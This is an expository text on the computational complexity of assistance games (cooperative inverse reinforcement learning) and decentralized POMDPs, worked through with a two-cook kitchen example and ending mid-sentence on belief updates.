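# Structural assumptions that make helping with hidden human goals tractable

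## What is the problem of helping someone whose goal is hidden, and what counts as tractable?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of two players who share a goal that only one of them, the human, knows. The other player is the assistant, which might be a kitchen robot, a program that completes a coder's work or a desktop tool that opens folders. Both players earn the same reward, so neither gains by misleading the other, and the difficulty comes only from their unequal knowledge. The assistant must infer the goal from the human's behaviour and help along the way, because if it waits until it is certain, its help often comes too late. The human's actions both advance the task and give the assistant evidence about the goal.

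In general, planning for two partners who each know different things is one of the hardest planning problems computer scientists have classified. Assistance games have extra structure that makes them easier, and researchers have added further assumptions that make some of them easy enough to solve outright. To judge those assumptions, we need a precise statement of the problem and some idea of what "easy" means.

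### A kitchen with one secret

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with two cooks. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At every step, the human and the assistant each add one unit of an ingredient or wait. Both get a reward of 1 if they make the dish the human wanted, and 0 otherwise. Malik and colleagues don't let the human announce the dish, to mimic the trouble people have in spelling out what they want.

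Suppose the meal must be ready after two steps and nobody can take an ingredient back out. The two cooks can then add at most four units. Soup needs all four, but a sandwich needs only three, so making one requires somebody to wait exactly once. Both dishes contain one unit of meat, so the assistant can safely start by adding it if the human doesn't. The assistant's second move is risky because, if the human started with bread, the sandwich still needs one more slice and the soup still needs two tomatoes, and no single move by the assistant suits both.

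### From one decision maker to two

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of planning, one decision maker sees the full state of the world at every step and chooses an action. The next state depends only on the current state and that action, perhaps with some randomness, and each step brings a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon is the number of steps over which reward counts. The assistant in the kitchen faces an MDP if someone tells it the dish and the human cooks by a fixed habit. The state is then the pile of ingredients, and the human's habit is part of what changes it.

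An assistant that doesn't know the dish faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision maker sees only signals about the state. The state now has a visible part, the ingredients, and a hidden part, the dish, and the human's moves are the signals. The assistant maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible dishes given everything observed so far. A solution is a plan with branches. For example, the assistant might add meat now, then add bread if the human adds a tomato or wait if the human adds bread.

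Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined the decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), a POMDP with several decision makers. The players share one reward, but each acts on its own observations. The kitchen would be a difficult Dec-POMDP if only the assistant could see into the fridge and only the human knew the dish. Each cook would then have to reason about what the other had seen and what the other had inferred from watching them. A solution is a joint policy, which gives each player a rule for acting on what it knows.

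An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP with lopsided knowledge: the human knows everything the assistant knows, and the goal besides. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it as a tuple,

$$M=\langle S,\ \{A_H, A_A\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma\rangle ,$$

whose parts are easy to find in the kitchen:

- $S$ is the set of world states, which both players see: the amounts of bread, meat and tomato so far, and the steps left.
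- $A_H$ and $A_A$ are the actions of the human and of the assistant. Each cook can add bread, meat or tomato, or wait.
- $T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_A)$ is the probability of the next state given the current one and both actions. In the kitchen the outcome is certain.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals, here sandwich and soup. The hidden goal θ is the one that the human has and the assistant cannot see.
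- $R(s, a_H, a_A; \theta)$ is the shared reward. Its form is no secret, but its value depends on θ.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the prior, the probability of each starting state and goal. Both players know it.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount. A reward that arrives $t$ steps into the game counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value.

Chance draws θ once, the human sees it, and it stays the same until the game ends. The players then choose policies $\pi_H$ and $\pi_A$ so as to maximise

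$$J(\pi_H,\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_{H,t},a_{A,t};\theta)\Big],$$

the expected sum of discounted rewards. The human's policy may depend on θ. The assistant's may depend only on the states and actions it has seen.

The order of moves varies between papers. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, both players act at once. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) lets the human go first, so the assistant can react within the same step. In the kitchen example, the assistant would see the human's first ingredient before choosing its own.

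The model comes from two lines of work. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described hidden-goal MDPs, where the goal might be a dish to cook or a folder to reach. The human follows a fixed policy, not necessarily a good one, and is treated as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function by watching someone act. That field usually assumes an expert who does the task efficiently without considering the observer. Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), makes the human a second decision maker, who may find it worthwhile to teach the machine. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies the later name "assistance game" to both lines of work.

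### What a tomato reveals

To learn anything from the human's moves, the assistant needs a model of how goals lead to actions. The usual choice is a Boltzmann-rational human, who picks actions with probability

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a_H;\theta)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the value of the action under goal θ and β measures how reliably the human picks good ones. At β = 0 the human acts at random. As β grows the errors die out, until the human chooses only among the best actions, evenly if several tie.

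After seeing an action, the assistant updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta')} .$$

Suppose the assistant in the two-step kitchen starts with meat, and the two dishes are equally likely at the outset. A human move has value 1 if perfect play afterwards can still produce the dish the human wants, and 0 otherwise. With β = 2, a move of value 1 has weight $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and a move of value 0 has weight 1. Whichever dish the human wants, two of the four moves have value 1, so each of those has probability 7.39/16.78, or about 0.44, and each of the other two has probability of about 0.06.

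| Human's first move | Probability if sandwich | Probability if soup | New belief in soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Tomato | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Wait | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Meat | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

If the human chooses a tomato, the probability that they want soup rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the probability that they want a sandwich and chose the tomato by mistake. The result also depends on the prior, so if this human wants a sandwich three days out of four, the same choice raises the probability of soup from 0.25 to only 0.71. Choosing bread leaves the probability unchanged at any β, because bread is equally sensible for both dishes.

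That tie between bread and the more informative moves depends on a modeling choice, because computing the value $Q$ requires an assumption about what the assistant will do next. The simplest human considered by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac values actions as if working alone. The human modeled by Malik and colleagues takes the assistant's planned response into account, and so would have a reason to prefer the tomato when the goal is soup. The two humans behave differently even though the formula is the same, so an assistant that expects the wrong one will misinterpret the human's actions.

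### Three different tasks

People use "solving an assistance game" for at least three jobs, and a theorem about one seldom settles another.

One task is to compute the best joint policy, choosing both players' rules together before the human learns θ. In the two-step kitchen, one such policy produces the right dish every time. The human starts with bread for a sandwich and with a tomato for soup. The assistant starts with meat, then waits if it saw bread and adds bread if it saw a tomato. The human adds whatever is still missing.

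Another job is to compute a best response, the policy that earns the most reward with a fixed policy of the other player. Suppose the human always opens with bread out of habit. The assistant learns nothing from this opening and has to guess the dish at its second move. If the dishes are equally likely, it succeeds half the time, which is the best any assistant could do with this human without knowing the dish in advance. An oracle, which knows the dish from the start, would succeed every time. Regret is the reward lost relative to a stated benchmark, so the best response here has a regret of one half against the oracle.

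Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistant's best response to expert behaviour can also fall short of the best joint policy. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the assistant watches, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, an expert who ignores the assistant makes two staples, worth 1.02 together, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But under the best joint policy, two staples would lead the assistant to make 90 staples, worth 45.9, whereas one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 so that the assistant's items are worth 4.1 more. Under that policy the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while an expert acting alone does so only when θ is exactly 1/2.

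The third job is to learn to cooperate by repeated play. This is difficult because more than one joint policy can be perfect. The cooks could also agree that waiting means sandwich and bread means soup. After the assistant adds meat, two slices of bread complete the sandwich or two tomatoes complete the soup, so this convention also works every time. But if the human follows the earlier convention and the assistant follows this one, the human will open with bread for a sandwich, and the assistant will take it to mean soup and add a tomato. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that computing an optimal pair of policies is not the same as solving the game, since real players also have to settle on the same pair.

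Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, separate the two difficulties. In their setting the players meet again and again, possibly with a new goal each time. The human acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and then both see the reward. They measure the pair's regret against the best fixed joint policy in hindsight. Coordination is hard because each player learns on its own. Computation would be hard even if one controller ran both players, because of the sheer number of joint policies, which in a single exchange is

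$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A_A|^{|A_H|} .$$

With two dishes and four actions each, that makes 4,096. With ten dishes it makes about 268 million.

Their benchmark, the best joint policy, is easier to match than an oracle that knows the goal. If a human wants one of twenty equally likely dishes but has only four possible actions, no code can distinguish all twenty in one exchange. Even the best joint policy would then sometimes fail where an oracle would not, so an assistant may have low regret against the best joint policy but high regret against the oracle.

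### What "tractable" means

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. An exponential-time algorithm, such as one that takes $2^n$ steps, soon becomes impractical because each extra unit of input doubles the work. To classify a planning problem, theorists turn it into the yes-or-no question of whether some policy has an expected reward of at least $K$. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering that question.

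A problem is hard for a class if an efficient procedure can translate every problem in the class into it. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Bernstein and colleagues give the standard classifications. For the planning problems, these assume a horizon shorter than the number of states.

| Class | What it contains | A complete problem | Proved different from P? |
|---|---|---|---|
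| P | Problems solvable in polynomial time | Planning in an MDP | – |
| NP | Problems whose solutions are checkable in polynomial time | Satisfiability: can some choice of true and false make a logical formula true? | No |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory | Planning in a POMDP | No |
| NEXP | Problems whose solutions are checkable in exponential time | Planning in a Dec-POMDP | Yes |

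Each class in the table contains the ones above it, but containment alone doesn't show that two classes differ, so the last column matters. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP is larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for general Dec-POMDPs. The hardness of POMDPs, and of the hidden-goal MDPs that Fern and colleagues proved equally hard, rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if PSPACE differs from P, which nearly every theorist believes but nobody has proved.

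P versus NP, the best-known question of this kind, was still open when Lance Fortnow reviewed it on December 3, 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Ten days before his review, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A proof that P differs from NP would also show that P differs from PSPACE, since PSPACE contains NP.

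Unproved assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, needs time exponential in the number of variables $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI had announced a refutation the day before. Every lower bound that relied on the hypothesis lost its premise, but there was no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

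A problem that is hard in theory can also be manageable in practice. Hardness results concern the worst case, so one family of difficult instances is enough to make a whole problem hard. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, existing solvers could still work well on the instances people care about. Fern and colleagues make a similar point about their own hardness proof. They call its instances "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones, because the human's actions reveal practically no information about the goal until it is too late to use it.

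A planner can also use an approximation algorithm, which guarantees a stated fraction of the optimal reward or a reward within a stated distance of it. Approximation can make an intractable problem tractable, though often only up to a certain accuracy. For repeated one-exchange games, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieve 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the optimal reward in polynomial time, apart from a loss from learning that becomes negligible per round over many rounds. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, where RP is roughly the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve with the help of coin flips.

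Last, a running time is polynomial in a particular quantity, and that quantity can be huge. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of goals is fast for two dishes. But Laidlaw and colleagues built a task in which the assistant helps construct a house in the video game Minecraft, and its goal set has more than $10^{400}$ members. No computer could list them, let alone update a separate probability for each. Their assistant instead pairs a search procedure with a neural network that predicts rewards and the human's actions. In tests with a simulated human, it cut the number of building actions the human took from about 200 to 158, and slightly more of the house got built. This evidence is experimental, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that methods of this kind have no proof of optimal play.

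## How hard is cooperation when both sides hold private information?

In the kitchen with two cooks, only the human has private information. In a real kitchen, both cooks may have some. Perhaps only the assistant has looked in the fridge and only the human has tasted the sauce. When each player knows something the other doesn't, planning for the pair becomes a general Dec-POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues proved that such planning is NEXP-complete even with two players, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. If NEXP is also larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as theorists believe, then the worst instances take longer than exponential time.

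The problem is in NEXP because a joint policy is at most exponentially large when the horizon is shorter than the number of states, so a guessed policy can be written down and its expected reward computed in exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the problem is also as hard as anything in NEXP by translating a tiling puzzle into a two-player game.

### A floor that neither player sees whole

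The puzzle gives the side length of a square board, a few types of tile, and lists of which types may sit side by side and which may sit one above the other. A particular type must go in the top-left corner. The question is whether the board can be filled without breaking the rules. This is NEXP-complete because the side length is written in binary. Twenty binary digits can describe a board a million squares wide, with a trillion squares to fill.

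In the simpler, first version of the proof, Bernstein and colleagues build a game that works like a quiz. Imagine a referee who picks two squares at random and shows one to each player. Each player names a tile for their own square without learning the other's square or answer. The referee then checks four rules:

- If the squares are the same, the tiles must be the same.
- If the first player's square is the top-left corner, its tile must be the required type.
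- If the first square is directly left of the second, the two tiles must be allowed side by side.
- If the first square is directly above the second, the two tiles must be allowed in that order.

The players get 0 if they break no rule and −1 otherwise. If the board can be filled, they can always get 0 by agreeing on one filling beforehand. Conversely, if they always get 0, their answers describe a correct filling, because the first rule forces both players to use the same map from squares to tiles and the other rules force that map to be legal. A fast planner for two players could therefore also solve the tile puzzle quickly.

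The game is hard because neither player knows what the other was asked. A player given one square can't tell whether the partner has the same square, its neighbour or one a thousand rows away, so the answer must fit every question the partner might have received. The players therefore have to fix a plan for the whole floor in advance. A single player who saw both squares could name any two tiles that go together.

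The translation is valid only if the game stays small, so the referee reveals the positions one binary digit at a time and keeps track only of how the two squares relate so far, such as whether they still look equal or adjacent. The quiz about a trillion squares takes about 80 steps and needs a modest number of states.

In this first version, some facts are hidden from both players, so the difficulty could come from those hidden facts or from the division of knowledge between the players. The later, full proof by Bernstein and colleagues settles this with a game in which the two players' observations together always determine the state. The players name their tiles and then repeat their positions digit by digit, and the relation between the squares enters the state only at that point. To make the players repeat their positions accurately, the game stores one digit of each position and penalises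 a player who repeats it wrongly. The partner can see which digit is stored, but the player who must repeat it cannot. Planning is still NEXP-complete, so divided knowledge is enough to make it hard.

### Why a shared belief doesn't rescue the planner

In a POMDP, the decision maker can forget its past observations and keep only its belief. Two players would need a joint belief, based on what both have observed. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) point out in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that a player could compute this belief from the model and both players' observations, but neither has the other's observations during play.

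One of their test problems illustrates the difficulty. Two players face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure, with equal odds. Each player can open a door or listen, and when both listen, each independently hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. If the first player hears it on the left, that player assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being there. Combining both players' evidence would raise this to 0.97 if the partner also heard it on the left, or return it to 0.50 if the partner heard it on the right. The first player doesn't know which side the partner heard, only that it was the left with probability 0.745.

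This matters because the players get a larger reward for opening the treasure door together than alone, and a smaller penalty for opening the tiger's door together. The first player must therefore predict the partner's action, which depends on what the partner heard and on what the partner expects the first player to do. In *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) say this mutual uncertainty is why the standard conversion of a POMDP into an MDP over beliefs doesn't work for several players.

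A single decision maker can choose the best action after each sequence of observations separately. With two players, the best action after one sequence depends on what the partner would do after every sequence the partner might have seen, so the planner has to choose all these actions together.

### Counting the policies

A deterministic policy assigns one action to every sequence of observations the player could have seen. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that some deterministic joint policy is always optimal, so a planner can ignore the random ones. With two possible observations per step and horizon $h$, a player may have to act after $1+2+4+\dots+2^{h-1}=2^h-1$ different sequences. With two actions to choose from each time, that makes

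$$2^{\,2^h-1}$$

policies per player, and the square of that number for the pair.

| Horizon | Observation sequences | Policies per player | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At horizon 10, each player has about 10³⁰⁸ policies. These figures already exclude many duplicates. A player who follows a deterministic rule can work out their own past actions from their observations, so the policy doesn't need to list those actions. Listing them would raise the count at horizon 3 from 128 to about two million.

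The number of policies rules out exhaustive search, but the tiling proof is needed to show that no efficient algorithm solves every instance. A lone decision maker in a POMDP with two actions and two observations has just as many policies, yet planning for it needs only polynomial memory.

### Assistance in a partly hidden world

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study assistance where neither player need see the whole state. A partially observable assistance game is the tuple

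$$M=\langle S,\{A_H,A_A\},T,\{\Theta,R\},\{\Omega_H,\Omega_A\},O,P_0,\gamma\rangle .$$

The new parts are $\Omega_H$ and $\Omega_A$, the sets of things the human and the assistant can observe, and $O(o_H,o_A\mid s',a_H,a_A)$, the probability that the human observes $o_H$ and the assistant observes $o_A$ after their actions $a_H$ and $a_A$ lead to state $s'$. As before, only the human sees θ.

Emmons and colleagues note that these games are computationally equivalent to two-player Dec-POMDPs, so finding the best joint policy is NEXP-hard. An assistance game becomes a Dec-POMDP if θ is treated as a part of the state that only the human observes. Conversely, any two-player Dec-POMDP is an assistance game in which Θ contains a single goal. The assistant in such a game has nothing to learn about what the human wants, but planning is still NEXP-hard.

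These games are therefore NEXP-hard because both sides make private observations of the world, not because the goal is hidden. For example, only the assistant may be able to see into the fridge, and only the human can taste the sauce. If the players could freely tell each other everything, they could plan as one decision maker. Some kinds of partial sharing also make planning easier. With an unlimited horizon, finding an optimal policy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case.

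### Restrictions that lower the cost

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, looked for easier classes of Dec-POMDP. In their running example, two robots try to meet on a grid. Each robot knows its own position but not the other's, and sometimes stays put when it tries to move. In every class below, the players' observations together determine the state.

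| Further assumption | Difficulty of planning |
|---|---|
| None | NEXP-complete |
| The task is to reach a goal state | NEXP-complete |
| Independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| Independent transitions and observations, one global goal state, equal action costs | P-complete |

In a goal-oriented problem, every action carries a penalty, and the players earn a reward only if they end in a goal state. Many assistance tasks have this form. For example, a dish is either ready on time or not. But having a clear goal doesn't make planning easier. Goldman and Zilberstein add a goal state to the tile game that the players reach only if their tiles fit, and the original proof still holds.

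Independence helps much more. Transitions are independent if the state splits into two parts, one per player, and each part changes only with its own player's actions:

$$P(s_1',s_2'\mid s_1,s_2,a_1,a_2)=P_1(s_1'\mid s_1,a_1)\,P_2(s_2'\mid s_2,a_2).$$

Observations are independent if what each player sees depends only on that player's own part and action. The meeting robots satisfy both conditions. They would violate the first if they could push the same obstacle from opposite sides, and the second if one robot's flashlight changed what the other could see.

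Under these conditions, each player knows their own part of the state exactly and past observations add nothing useful, so a policy needs only the player's current part and the time. For a robot on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 steps to go, the policy is a table of 2,000 entries. Tables like this are small enough to check in polynomial time, which puts the problem in NP. Choosing the two players' tables is still hard because the reward depends on both. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independence would bring the problem below NEXP if the players' combined observations didn't reveal the state.

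With one global goal state and equal costs, even that difficulty disappears. Each robot takes the quickest route to its own part of the goal, so the planner solves two separate MDPs. The same approach works for several possible meeting places, as long as a robot heading for the best one never reaches a position where switching to another would be better. The planner computes the routes to each place and keeps the best pair.

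### Could an assistant live with these restrictions?

Under independent transitions, neither player's actions affect the other's state. This rules out most physical help, such as handing the human a knife, opening a door for them or adding meat to a shared pot. The assistant can still work in parallel, for instance by cleaning one room while the human cleans another, and the reward can depend on the state of both rooms.

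With independent observations, the assistant also cannot infer the goal from the human's actions, because those actions don't affect what it sees. If the goal is in the human's part of the state, the assistant never gets any evidence about it. Under the best joint policy, the assistant then follows a plan based on the prior, and the human, who knows that plan, adapts to it. The P-complete class goes further and assumes that both players know the single goal state from the start.

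Allen and Zilberstein show in *Complexity of Decentralized Control* that planning usually becomes much harder again when the players can interact a little. They study problems in which each player knows their own part of the state and earns a separate reward, but a step by one player can enable a step by the other, as when an assistant heats the oven so that the human can bake. Planning in these problems is again NEXP-complete.

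The problem is also NEXP-complete if the players affect each other only by changing which actions the others can take. In Allen and Zilberstein's example, two people ignore each other but share one rowboat, so whoever rows across the stream first leaves the other without a boat.

Their most useful positive result is that the problem drops back into NP if the number of enabling links grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Doubling the states then adds at most a fixed number of links. A long job with a few planned handovers might qualify, but cooking together from shared ingredients doesn't, because almost every move changes what the other cook should do next.

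### Settling for less than the best

A planner might accept a joint policy that is close to optimal, and the tile game by itself doesn't rule this out. On a board a million squares wide, the referee can ask about roughly 10²⁴ pairs of squares, so players whose answers clash on just one pair lose almost nothing on average.

Rabinovich and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) that guaranteeing a reward within a given distance ε of the optimum is also NEXP-hard. They modelled the players as provers in an interactive protocol, where a questioner interrogates parties who can't confer. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) reports that even finding a locally optimal joint policy, which neither player can improve by changing only their own part, is NP-hard.

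Particular instances can still be much easier. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) search for policies that use only each player's last few observations, and they discard most unfinished candidates along the way. They also compute an upper limit on the optimal reward by solving an easier version of the problem in which the players occasionally learn the state. On a standard test in which robots push boxes, their policies came within 1 percent of that limit at horizons of up to 100, which shows that the policies are close to optimal without requiring anyone to compute the optimum.

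The method depends on the players not needing a long memory. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a problem's difficulty by the memory required for optimal play as well as by its size. The tile game is very demanding by that measure, because a player who forgets one digit of the position no longer knows which square to answer for. Assistance can also require a long memory, since the human's choice of a tomato at the first step may be the best evidence of the intended dish, and an assistant that kept only its last few observations would soon lose it.

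## What is gained if the goal is the only secret?

Suppose both cooks can see everything in the kitchen and watch each other work, so the dish is the only thing one knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that planning for the pair then reduces to a POMDP, a problem for a single decision maker. Their proof relies on the common-information approach, a general method from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012). The method uses the knowledge that players usually have in common even when they can't share everything they know.

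### Planning from what both players know

Nayyar and colleagues introduce the idea with a single decision. In a kitchen version of their example, both cooks can see whether the oven is on, but only the assistant has looked in the fridge and only the human has tasted the sauce. Each of these facts has two possible values, and each cook chooses between two actions. A cook's policy gives an action for each of the four combinations of oven state and private fact, so each cook has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies and the pair has 16² = 256.

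Since both cooks know whether the oven is on, a planner can treat the two cases separately. If the oven is on, each cook needs only a rule that maps their private fact to an action. There are four such rules per cook and 16 combinations for the pair. The same is true if the oven is off, so the planner compares 16 + 16 = 32 combinations instead of 256. It still finds the best policy, because the expected reward is a sum of one term for each case and no rule appears in both terms.

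Nayyar and colleagues describe this planner as a coordinator, an imaginary decision maker who sees only the common information. Because the coordinator doesn't know how the sauce tastes, it gives each player a prescription, which is a rule from private information to an action. For example, it could tell the human to add salt if the sauce is bland and stir otherwise.

In *Decentralized stochastic control*, Mahajan and Mannan (2013) explain why the coordinator has to choose rules rather than actions. A single calculation that guides both players can use only what both of them know, so if it chose actions directly, it would ignore everything the players know privately.

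### From one decision to many

In a longer task, each player's knowledge at step $t$ splits into the common information $c_t$ and that player's private information, $\ell_t^H$ for the human and $\ell_t^A$ for the assistant. Each step then has four parts:

1. The coordinator looks at $c_t$ and chooses a prescription for each player, $\gamma_t^H$ and $\gamma_t^A$.
2. Each player applies the prescription to their private information, so the human does $\gamma_t^H(\ell_t^H)$ and the assistant does $\gamma_t^A(\ell_t^A)$.
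3. The world changes, both players earn the reward, and each makes new observations.
4. Some of the new information becomes common, according to a rule fixed in advance, and the coordinator adds it to $c_t$.

The coordinator faces a POMDP. The hidden state is the world state together with both players' private information, the action is the pair of prescriptions, and the observation is whatever information has just become common to both players. The hidden state and the prescriptions determine both players' actions, and therefore the reward and the probabilities of the next hidden state and observation. Knowing the earlier history wouldn't improve these predictions, as the definition of a POMDP requires.

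The coordinator can therefore summarise the past in a belief $\mu$ over hidden states and plan backwards from the last step. If $V_t(\mu)$ is the most reward the pair can expect from step $t$ onwards, then, leaving out the discount,

$$V_t(\mu)=\max_{\gamma^H,\,\gamma^A}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t+V_{t+1}(\mu')\ \big|\ \mu,\gamma^H,\gamma^A\,\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mu'$ is the belief after the next piece of common information arrives. This is a dynamic program: the planner solves the last step for every belief, uses those values to solve the step before, and continues back to the start.

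Planning this way loses nothing, because a strategy for the coordinator is another way of writing a joint policy. A joint policy gives each player an action for every combination of common and private information, so fixing the common information leaves a pair of prescriptions, one for each player. Conversely, the coordinator uses only what both players know, so each player can do the coordinator's calculation alone and then follow their own prescription. Given the same random outcomes, both versions produce the same actions at every step and so the same reward.

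This also avoids the trouble with beliefs in the tiger problem, because both players can compute the coordinator's belief and will agree on it. They still can't predict each other's actions, but each knows the exact rule the other is applying.

Mahajan and Mannan warn that improving one player's policy at a time, instead of using the coordinator, can end in a pair of policies far worse than the best pair, even though neither player can improve it alone. Suppose that in the two-step kitchen the human opens with bread for either dish, while the assistant adds meat and then waits, whatever it sees. They can make every sandwich but no soup. The assistant can't do better on average by changing only its own policy, because the human's opening is the same for both dishes. The human can't do better alone either, because soup needs four ingredients and the assistant adds only one. To do better, they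 have to change both policies together, as the coordinator does.

*Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) reports the same difference in experiments on six tiny games modelled on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. A standard learning algorithm applied to the coordinator's problem solved all six games. None of the five methods that trained the players without a coordinator solved more than four.

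### Why private information must stay small

The approach works under conditions that Nayyar and colleagues call partial history sharing:

- Common information only accumulates. If the players could lose some of it, the coordinator could no longer update its belief from the previous one.
- A player's next private information depends only on their current private information, their action and their new observation. If it also depended on the common information, the coordinator's hidden state would have to include the entire common history, which grows at every step.
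- The number of possible values of each player's private information stays below a fixed limit.

Mahajan and Mannan point out that tasks with a finite horizon don't need the last condition, because private information can take only finitely many values by the end. But that finite number can still be enormous. A player with $|A_i|$ actions and $|L_i|$ possible values of private information has

$$|A_i|^{|L_i|}$$

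prescriptions, and the coordinator has to consider every combination of the players' prescriptions, as Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019) note in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. Suppose each player has two actions and privately receives one of two signals at every step. After three signals a player could have seen eight different sequences, which makes 256 prescriptions. After five signals it is 32 sequences and about 4.3 billion prescriptions, and those are the options for just one player at one step.

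Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains why no cleverer translation can avoid this growth in general. If a fast procedure could turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of modest size, polynomial memory would be enough to solve every problem in NEXP. PSPACE, EXP and NEXP would then be the same class, which theorists don't expect.

How much the coordinator helps therefore depends on how much information the players share. If they share everything, a prescription is just an action, and the problem is an ordinary POMDP. With no shared information, the coordinator sees nothing during play and has to fix every rule in advance.

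### One secret that never grows

In an assistance game, both players see the world state and each other's actions, so all of that is common information. The assistant has no private information, and its prescription is simply an action $a_A$. The human's only private information is θ, so the human's prescription is a rule

$$\delta:\Theta\to A_H$$

that gives an action for each possible goal. In the kitchen, bread for a sandwich and a tomato for soup is one such rule.

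If the goal is the only secret, the coordinator's hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$. When the coordinator chooses $(\delta,a_A)$, the human takes action $\delta(\theta)$, the reward is $R(s,\delta(\theta),a_A;\theta)$, the next state has probability $T(s'\mid s,\delta(\theta),a_A)$, and $\theta$ stays the same. These depend only on the current pair and the coordinator's choice, so the hidden state has $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ possible values, however long the game lasts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as Theorem 1.

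The two-step kitchen has 46 world states: the empty pot at the start, 10 possible sets of ingredients after one step and 35 after two. With two dishes, that makes 92 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to record each player's private observations so far.

### Why the assistant needs only its belief

Like any decision maker in a POMDP, the coordinator needs only its belief. Here the world state is visible, so the only uncertainty is about θ, and the coordinator can base its choice on the current state $s$ and the belief $b$ over goals. It follows that some optimal joint policy has this form:

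$$a_A=f(s,b),\qquad a_H=g(s,b,\theta).$$

The assistant can forget how the ingredients got into the pot and who added them, as long as it remembers its belief about the human's goal (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Corollary 1). The human needs to know this belief as well as the goal, because the human's best action may depend on what the assistant has already worked out. The human can compute the belief because it depends only on what both players have seen.

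The corollary is about the two policies together. Nayyar and colleagues caution that if one player uses other parts of the common history, the other player may need them too. For example, the human might stop cooking for a while after the assistant has twice added the wrong ingredient. The assistant would then have to remember its mistakes to predict the human, even if those mistakes didn't change its belief about the dish.

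Updating the belief is also simple when the human follows the prescription exactly. After seeing the action $a_H$, the assistant rules out every goal for which the prescription gave a different action and rescales the rest:

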